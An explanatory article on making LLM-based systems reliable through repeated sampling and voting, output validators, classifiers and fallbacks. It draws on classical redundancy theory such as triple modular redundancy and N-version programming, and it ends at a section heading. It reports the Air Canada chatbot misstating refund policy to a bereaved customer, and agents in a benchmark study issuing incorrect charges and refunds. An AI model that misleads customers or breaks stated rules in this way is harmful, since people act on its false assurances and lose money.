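# Redundancy, output checking and fallback as ways to make systems built on large language models reliable

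## What it means for a language model to fail, and what can be built around it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues the text it is given, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies use LLMs in customer-service chats, search tools and coding assistants, and in *agents*, programs in which the model also takes actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. LLMs make mistakes, and a wrong answer can look just like a correct one. Engineers have long built reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. They use more than one means of doing the same job (redundancy), check the output, and give the system a harmless action to take if the output fails the check (a fallback). Developers now use all three methods with LLMs, and how much they help depends on how the model fails.

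### How a model produces an answer, and why the answer changes

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this choice, which involves chance when the temperature is above zero and should always be the most likely token when it is zero. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one different choice near the start can lead to a different answer.

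Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different texts. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differ because the server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

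*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, and matters most between about 0.2 and 0.8. It matters more in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early on can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy. The noise can be removed. Using arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, He got 1,000 identical texts, though in a separate speed test such routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. These routines only make the output repeatable, so if the most likely text is false, the server will produce the same false text every time.

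### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to match the distribution of text. Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern, so a sentence giving any of the 364 wrong dates is as plausible as one giving the right date. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier derived a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

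Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. (If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better only when p was above one half.) Developers who tune models to score well on such tests are tuning them to bluff, and bluffs tend to be specific, giving a date rather than a season, for example.

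*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. He then bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline's real policy ruled out refunds after travel, and it refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him.

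### Demands, failures and how often they meet

The customer's question was a *demand*, meaning one request on which the system must act correctly, and the reply was a *failure*. An LLM may answer the same question differently another time, so each input x has a probability of failure, θ(x), which is the chance that a newly generated answer to it is wrong. One can estimate θ(x) by asking the same question many times and calculating the fraction of wrong answers.

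Some questions come up far more often than others. The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that a system meets in use. If p(x) is the frequency of input x, then

probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) · θ(x),

summed over all inputs. Take an assistant (the figures are invented) with θ = 0.002 on routine questions and θ = 0.3 on unusual ones. If 5% of questions are unusual, it fails on about 1.7% of demands. Then a storm cancels a day's flights, unusual questions rise to 20%, and the same assistant fails on 6.2%. Nobody has touched the model. A benchmark score is this same sum with the benchmark's mix of questions in place of the real one, which is one reason why it may be a poor guide to use.

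In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, but treat a system as reliable when it finds its reasoning unsupported and refers the matter to a person. Without some such convention, a fallback could never improve a system's measured reliability. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition applies to agents, because an agent on the open web does not face a fixed mix of demands. This objection is weaker for an assistant that answers questions about one company's rules, where the logs are a fair sample of what people ask.

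### What an average hides

Two systems can have the same 90% accuracy but fail in different ways. System A has θ(x) = 0.1 on every input, while System B has θ(x) = 0 on 90% of inputs and θ(x) = 1 on the other 10%. If each question is asked twice, A gets both answers wrong 1% of the time and B does so 10% of the time. However, if someone can identify the inputs on which B fails, a person can handle those and leave the rest to B. Dividing the work this way wouldn't help with A, because it is equally likely to fail on every input.

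Averages also mislead when a task has many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 10,000. These calculations need the condition about earlier steps. If we know only that 1% of tasks go wrong at each of the 100 steps, the share of tasks with no errors could be anywhere from 0%, if different tasks go wrong at each step, to 99%, if the same tasks go wrong every time. It is about 37% if the steps fail independently, but a per-step success rate doesn't show whether they do.

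### Random variation and systematic faults

System A's errors are *random variation*, so a new sample may well be right. System B has a *systematic fault*, which produces the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Real models show both, and cases in between. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The output varied but θ(x) was still close to 1, so variation among the answers does not show that another sample is likely to be right.

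Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. For each question that a model got wrong at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and they labelled the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They tested nine models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors would persist if the model were sampled again.

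Those self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. Tan's group scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions, it scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, because self-consistent errors vary so little. A detector trained on the model's internal activity, which doesn't rely on that variation, provides stronger evidence because its score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. However, the group labelled errors as self-consistent based on only fifteen samples. A wrong answer with a 95% chance on each draw will appear in all fifteen almost half the time, so some of these errors would prove inconsistent with more sampling. The tests also included no frontier model, so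 it is a guess that the trend continues in the much stronger models of late 2026.

A failure of any of these kinds is *detected* if something in the system has flagged it and *undetected* otherwise. The Air Canada reply went undetected until the customer asked for his money.

### How reliability has moved as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems, and drew from them four dimensions of reliability for AI agents:

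- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs under the same conditions turn out alike.
- *Robustness*: whether performance holds up when tools break, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense: how often the agent breaks a stated rule, and how much harm follows when it does.

They published a first version in February 2026. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded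 instructions, injected faults into the tools, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, and the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because whether the difference in reliability is small depends somewhat on the scale. A score of 0.69 is more than twice as far from a perfect 1 as a score of 0.87. The score also measures consistency separately from success by design, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, about the same as one with 79.1% accuracy.

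The separate measurements are easier to interpret. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs end alike and 0 when they split evenly. The agents averaged between 0.55 and 0.87. With five runs per task, even 0.87 implies that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others in roughly 14 to 20% of tasks. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language summary of the first version, gives a lower range of 30 to 75%. That range came from a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so it was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs ended alike.

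Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording the request reduced accuracy more, to between 76% and 96% of its original level, depending on the agent. Agents broke no rules in 67% to 99% of tasks, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

Failures are hard to catch because an agent's confidence is often a poor guide to which tasks it got wrong. Newer models' confidence matches their average success rate fairly well, but an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right on 80% of them gives no hint which fifth to check. Fifteen agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on how well their confidence ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent scored 0.54.

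Rabanser and colleagues concede that a straight line through their first results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last, though they have not measured this. They also think an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering.

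### A policy assistant with the devices in place

Suppose an airline runs an assistant to answer customers' questions about its refund policy. A customer writes that he flew to a funeral last week and asks whether he can still claim the bereavement fare, but the current policy does not allow him to.

A search program finds the relevant policy passages and sends them to an LLM with the question. The LLM generates five answers, and the program keeps the conclusion that most of them share. This voting can filter out random errors, such as one wrong answer in five, but not an error that all five answers repeat.

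The chosen answer goes to a *validator*, here a second model that judges whether the passages support the answer. A validator can catch systematic faults if it does not fail on the same inputs as the first model. A fault in one model is often absent from another. In Tan's study, a second, larger model from a different family made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the first model made self-consistent errors. When the validator rejects an answer, the program can ask for a new one, which helps if the error was random.

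The next check is a *post-hoc classifier*, which screens the finished text for defined kinds of unacceptable content, such as another customer's personal details. It can stop such content whether the cause was random or systematic. It isn't designed to catch a false statement about refunds that is otherwise polite and harmless. Both checks can produce a *false alarm*, by rejecting something acceptable, or a *miss*, by passing something unacceptable.

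If a check fails and a retry does not fix the problem, the fallback shows the customer the policy paragraph word for word and passes the question to a member of staff. This is a *safe state* for this assistant, because the customer has to wait but is not misled. The fallback can only handle failures that have been detected.

Now suppose someone forgot to delete last year's policy, which allowed claims for 90 days after travel, and the search program retrieves that page. All five answers are yes. The validator receives the same page and rates the answer as well supported. The classifier flags nothing, the fallback never starts, and the customer gets a wrong answer that passed every check. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail for the same reason. Pan and colleagues describe a version of it in a workshop, where a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded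 procedure, a language model presents it as current, and the technician carries it out.

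## Generating several answers and voting

The airline assistant's first defence against errors is to generate five answers and take a vote. In the 1950s and 1960s, computer engineers calculated how voting could make unreliable hardware more reliable. By their calculations, voting can greatly reduce errors if the voters err independently, but errors in answers sampled from one language model are only partly independent.

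### Three machines and a majority

John von Neumann described the basic arrangement in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). Three identical machines receive the same data, and a voter passes on whatever result at least two of them give. Suppose each machine errs with probability q, independently of the others. The system fails if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three do, which has probability q³. Adding these gives

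system failure = 3q² − 2q³.

If each machine errs 1% of the time, the system errs 0.03% of the time. If each errs 10% of the time, the system errs 2.8% of the time, a much smaller relative improvement. At an error rate of 50%, voting gives no improvement, and above that the majority is wrong more often than a single machine.

Von Neumann also allowed for mistakes by the voter. If three machines err independently with probability q each, and the voter errs with probability ε, the system fails with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³). When ε is below one half, this is never less than ε, so improving the machines can't bring the system's failure rate below the voter's error rate.

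The formula also holds only if the machines err independently. Three machines that always err together fail as often as one. Three machines can even do worse than one. If each errs 1% of the time and errors always occur in exactly two machines at once, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, gave the arrangement its usual name and asked how large each triplicated part should be. In their example, a single computer has a 37% chance of running without failure for as long as its average lifetime. Using three whole copies and a voter lowers that chance to 31%, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. Dividing the computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one, with voting between them, raises the chance to 95%. Each module is reliable enough for voting to help, and the next vote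 corrects an error before it can combine with another.

### One model, many samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting to LLMs. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses per question and kept the most common final answer. This method, which they called *self-consistency*, raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on a set of school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response did no better than counting votes equally.

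When a question has many possible wrong answers, the right one can win this kind of vote without a majority, for example with 30% of the votes if each wrong answer gets fewer. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. But voting can only help if the model sometimes produces the right answer. When asked to join the last letters of four words, the smallest model they tested scored zero both with a single answer and with a vote among 40.

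The samples for any one question are independent, as the formula assumes, but samples across a set of questions are not, because θ(x), the chance of a wrong answer, varies from one question to the next.

### Where more votes lead

When a question has two possible answers and each vote is wrong with probability θ, adding votes drives the majority's error towards 0 if θ is below one half and towards 1 if θ is above it. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, for θ below one half, the majority of n votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − θ)²). The error falls slowly when θ is close to one half. At θ = 0.4, the bound guarantees an error below 1% only from 231 votes. For questions with more than two answers, Chen and colleagues prove in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) that the vote converges on the model's single most likely answer,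 whether or not it is right.

A test set usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose that each of 100 questions has two possible answers, and that θ is 0.05 for 90 of them and 0.8 for the other 10.

| Votes | Error on the 90 | Error on the 10 | Error on all 100 | Formula applied to the 12.5% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 80.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 89.6% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
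| 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 96.7% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |

Three votes cut the error rate from 12.5% to 9.6%, whereas applying the formula to the average error rate alone would predict 4.3%. Five votes remove nearly all the errors on the easy questions. Beyond that, more votes mainly remove the occasional right answer to a hard question, so the overall error rate slowly rises again to 10%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen's group with showing that mixtures of easy and hard questions can produce this reversal.

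A developer therefore can't predict from average accuracy how much voting will help. For two-answer questions, Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proposes putting each question in a labelled test set to the model twice. In the example, both answers would be wrong on 6.6% of questions, compared with only 1.6% if errors were independent. From the single and double error rates, Liu's formulas put the error after three votes between 7.4% and 12.9%, which rules out 4.3%. With unlimited votes, the same two rates allow an error anywhere from about 0.8% to 24%. A real test set would add sampling error to all these figures. Liu also derives a rule of thumb that three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The example narrowly fails this condition even though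 voting helps there, so failing it doesn't prove that voting is useless.

Measurements on real questions resemble the example. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tracked accuracy question by question with up to 128 votes, for four models on seven benchmarks. On most questions, accuracy stayed at 1, stayed at 0, rose towards 1 or fell towards 0 as votes were added. For every model and benchmark, the average question reached its best accuracy with at most half the votes that the benchmark as a whole needed, because the questions that improved slowly determined how many votes the benchmark needed.

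On a task that is too hard for the model, voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Compared with a single answer, a vote among 64 samples lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains were rarer but larger. A small change in the average can therefore hide large changes in both directions on individual questions. Both models' single answers were wrong about two thirds of the time or more, so the result is not evidence against voting on tasks that a model mostly gets right. Agreement among the samples was also a weak guide to correctness. On the questions where the better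 model's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

### What repetition adds to reasoning models

Voting became well known through its use with models that often made mistakes in school arithmetic. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, showed this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off, so each model could be compared with itself. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same question matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

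Reasoning made errors more concentrated, which should make voting less useful. But it also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled on those mathematics problems. Across eight models, voting on these problems added 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of reasoning models and 3.5 to that of the others. In both groups, this reduced errors by about a quarter compared with a single answer. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes that came with signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain count.

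Majority voting picks the wrong answer when most samples agree on it. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives an example, a competition problem about how many rearrangements of six objects put every object back in its place when carried out six times in a row. Of sixteen samples, four gave the right answer, 396, and twelve gave 1.

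Whether the remaining gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how much harm an error does. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a mathematics benchmark with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which took about fifteen times as many tokens as one. Loo considers this wasteful, but the failure rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which an engineer who needs a dependable part might find worthwhile. The benchmark has only 500 problems, so at most ten wrong answers became two. A second model also chose among the samples, instead of a simple vote count. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained just 0.4 points from twenty samples on a question-answering benchmark.

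A model that reads all the samples can sometimes find a right answer that majority voting would discard. In *HeavySkill* (2026), this method did better than majority voting and correctly answered some questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. However, it can also replace a right majority answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counted corrected answers (rescues) and spoiled answers (regressions) separately, and found that methods with similar gains in accuracy can differ in how many right answers they spoil. Net gain is therefore the wrong measure when spoiling a right answer does more harm than leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

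### MAKER and the million-step task

Lyons and Vanderkulk found that voting works best on small parts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting on small parts to a long task for language models. They chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading reasoning models began to fail beyond five or six disks.

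Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. A fresh call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. The program discards any reply that is too long (over 750 tokens in the main run) or breaks the required format, and draws another.
3. It keeps drawing until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this first-to-ahead-by-k voting.
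4. It passes the winning move and position to the next call, and nothing else.

Let p be the chance that a valid reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with one another. The lead then goes up and down like a gambler's winnings, and the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which leaves only a 34% chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 steps. With k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%. Each extra vote of required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The k needed for a given chance of success therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

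Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without long reasoning, because they expected it to succeed at the lowest cost of the commercial models they tried. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, for which k = 3 is enough. The full run got all 1,048,575 moves right, and the first three votes settled the great majority of steps.

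Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The program writes each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last, and in the wrong replies among the published samples, the model read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these replies made the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so they were counted as different answers. The right answer eventually won, helped somewhat by this split in the wrong votes.

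That step was an extreme case, but other steps also produced repeated errors. If every step had had the same small error rate and the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted long replies and used a program to repair faulty formatting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of the repeated errors. The error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, where the model tended to repeat itself. These replies were too rare to affect the average much, but they were concentrated on particular steps. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no reason the researchers could identify.

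A single step where a wrong answer was more likely than the right one could have ruined the run. Suppose the right answer to one step has a 40% chance on each draw and one wrong answer has the other 60%. With k = 3, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time, even if the other million steps are all correct. Raising k to 4 lowers this to 16%. The method needs the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, and a small test sample can easily miss the steps where it isn't. In the preliminary test, which ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times.

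The task also suited the method because the prompt supplied a rule that determines every move: if the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move of another disk. A short conventional program can follow this rule without error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could devise one. In a smaller experiment, they had models divide multiplication problems into parts themselves and vote on both the divisions and the results. The system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a first step towards doing without a supplied strategy, though multiplication problems still have exact answers.

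It also helped that a complete description of the puzzle fits in three short lists. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that in a million-step task, the failure rate of each vote and the rate of information loss between steps must both be around one in a million or lower. If one handover in 100,000 lost something essential, the task would succeed about once in 36,000 attempts, even with perfect voting. MAKER avoids this by passing on the entire position. A program halfway through a customer's complaint or a large software project would usually have to pass on a summary that leaves things out.

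### Voting on free text

A program can count votes only if it can tell which answers are the same. This is easy when the answer is a number, a multiple-choice letter or a disk move. When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, they limited it to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could extend to open text if there were a good way to measure whether two texts agree.

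The airline's customer might receive any of these replies: "No, you can't claim after you have travelled", "Claims must reach us before departure", and "No, unless you applied before your flight". Under exact comparison, these are three different answers with one vote each. A person would group the first two but might hesitate over the third, which adds an exception. If the policy contains that exception, the third reply is the best, but a vote could reject it for being unusual.

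One remedy is to vote on a small, fixed part of the answer. The assistant can ask the model to state its conclusion in each reply as yes, no or unclear, count the results, and show the customer one of the replies with the winning conclusion. The vote checks only the conclusion, so it won't catch a wrong deadline or an invented form in that reply. The assistant could also extract the deadline as a separate field and vote on that, but the developer must know in advance which details matter.

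Alternatively, a second model can judge which replies mean the same. That model is part of the voter, and von Neumann's formula shows how accurate it must be. Suppose that on every question, each reply independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the grouping makes the voter pick the wrong side 2% of the time. Voting among three replies then lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.7%. If the grouping causes a wrong pick 5% of the time, the error rate is 5.7%, which is worse than using a single reply.

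A model can also merge the replies into one new text. This avoids having to match them, but the model may add a claim that appeared in none of the originals.

### The cost in calls and delay

Generating five answers takes about five times as many tokens as generating one. The MAKER run needed at least three million calls for a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve. According to the paper's formulas, the computation needed grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because the winning margin k has to grow too. It would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because matching votes would then have to agree on a whole sequence of moves.

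Many of these calls are unnecessary on easy questions. *EMS* (2026) takes votes one at a time and stops once the remaining votes can't change the result. In a best-of-five vote with two possible answers and θ = 0.05, the program can usually stop after three calls, and needs 3.2 on average. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide when to stop, so that hard questions get more samples than easy ones. Loo cites two earlier methods of this kind, one of which cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. Stopping early doesn't change which answer wins in the long run, and a program that stops when its samples agree will also stop when they agree on a wrong answer.

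Calling the model one vote at a time saves money but makes the user wait. Sending all five calls at once is faster, but a program that needs every reply must wait for the slowest. If each reply has a 5% chance of taking more than ten seconds (an invented figure), at least one of the five will do so 23% of the time. If the program instead answers as soon as three replies agree, it still pays for all five calls, but it has to wait that long only when at least three replies are slow, about 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% assumes that the fast replies agree and that replies are slow independently, but a busy server delays them together.

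When the model acts as an agent, the vote has to come before the action. The airline's program can generate five refund proposals and compare the amounts, but it must issue only one refund. In a task with many such actions, each round of voting adds to the total time, because each step depends on the result of the one before. At one second per round, a million consecutive steps would take about twelve days.

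## Why separately written versions fail together

Separately written programs fail together far more often than chance would predict. Software engineers found this decades before language models could write programs, and it is also true of the programs that AI coding agents write now. The reason for using several people or several different models is that a mistake by one should rarely turn up in the work of another, whereas samples from one model repeat its mistakes because they all come from the same network.

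### Several programs from one specification

Triple modular redundancy, in which a voter compares the outputs of three identical machines, protects against one machine breaking down. It can't correct a mistake in the program, because all three machines run the same one. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* to address this. N teams each write a program from the same specification (the document that states what the program must do) without communicating. The system runs all N programs on every input, and a voter passes on the majority result.

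Writing several versions of a program separately is meant to prevent common-cause failure. Copies of one program share every fault, whereas separately written versions share only the faults that several teams introduce. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it in 1985, was that such faults would rarely cause similar errors in two versions at once. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson quote the passage in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

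Engineers relied heavily on this conjecture. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, at least two will fail together on about three demands in a million. Some engineers concluded that each version would need less testing. Others wanted to test two versions by running both on many inputs and treating matching outputs as proof of correctness. That saves the work of finding the right answers, but it can't reveal an error that both versions make. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a proposal to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By then, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

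### The Eckhardt–Lee result

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that even when teams write programs independently, we should not expect the programs to fail independently. Their model treats the program a team writes as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to the specification. The input is also random and follows the operational profile. Here θ(x) is the share of those possible programs that fail on input x. A finished program either always fails on x or never does, so the randomness is in which program the team writes. The same mathematics applies to a language model, although its randomness arises anew with each answer.

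For one particular input x, learning that the first team's program fails tells us nothing about the second team's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over inputs and Var(θ), the variance, measures how widely θ spreads around that average. The term (E[θ])² is the answer one gets by multiplying the two failure rates as if the programs failed independently. A variance is never negative, so the true figure can't be lower than that, and it equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

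The voting example, in which θ was 0.05 on 90 inputs and 0.8 on the other 10, also applies to two separately written programs. Both fail on 6.6% of demands. The square of the 12.5% average failure rate accounts for 1.6 points of that, and the variance of θ accounts for the rest. The variance adds to joint failures because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. The ten hard inputs account for 64% of the first program's failures, so once it has failed, the chance that the second fails on the same input rises from 12.5% to 53%, even though neither team copied from the other.

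Two programs can also check each other, with the system switching to a fallback when they disagree. In this example, exactly one program is wrong on 11.8% of demands, and the system detects these errors because the programs disagree. Both are wrong on another 6.6%, and the system misses the failure if they give the same wrong answer.

The programs' failures are dependent because θ varies between inputs, so making the programs better on average does not make them independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no programmer makes an error on about 99% of inputs, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 demands. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions were enough to get below one failure in a billion, but it takes seventeen. In another of their examples, seven versions were best and adding more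 made the system less reliable, the same reversal that Chen's group later described for votes among language-model samples.

The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair can have faults on entirely separate inputs, and then the two programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but nobody can count on that in advance. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, also applies the reasoning to physical components whose chance of failing varies with their surroundings. For example, two pumps that both work poorly in the cold will tend to fail at the same time.

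### When different methods can beat independence

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so that each method has its own difficulty function. For methods A and B,

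P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method B also has ten hard inputs, but different ones. Each program still fails on 12.5% of demands, but both fail together on only 1.0%. If the methods share one hard input, both fail on 1.6%, exactly what independence would give. If they share five, both fail on 3.8%, and if they share all ten, the rate is back to 6.6%. One shared input is therefore enough to remove the advantage over independence, but even with five, the two programs fail together much less often than two programs from one method.

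Developers rarely know which inputs are difficult for a given method. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that measuring θ for even one input would take many separately written programs, which is practical only in an experiment. They also warn that the second method might be so much worse overall that having different weak points doesn't make up for it.

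With majority voting, three programs that use different methods can be less reliable than three that use the same one. Suppose three rare kinds of input each make up 1% of demands. Method A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Any one program fails on 2% of demands, and so do three programs that all use method A. But if each program uses a different method, two of the three fail on every rare input, so the vote fails on 3%. When two programs' results are compared, only one program needs to be right on each input, but a vote of three needs at least two to be right.

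### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

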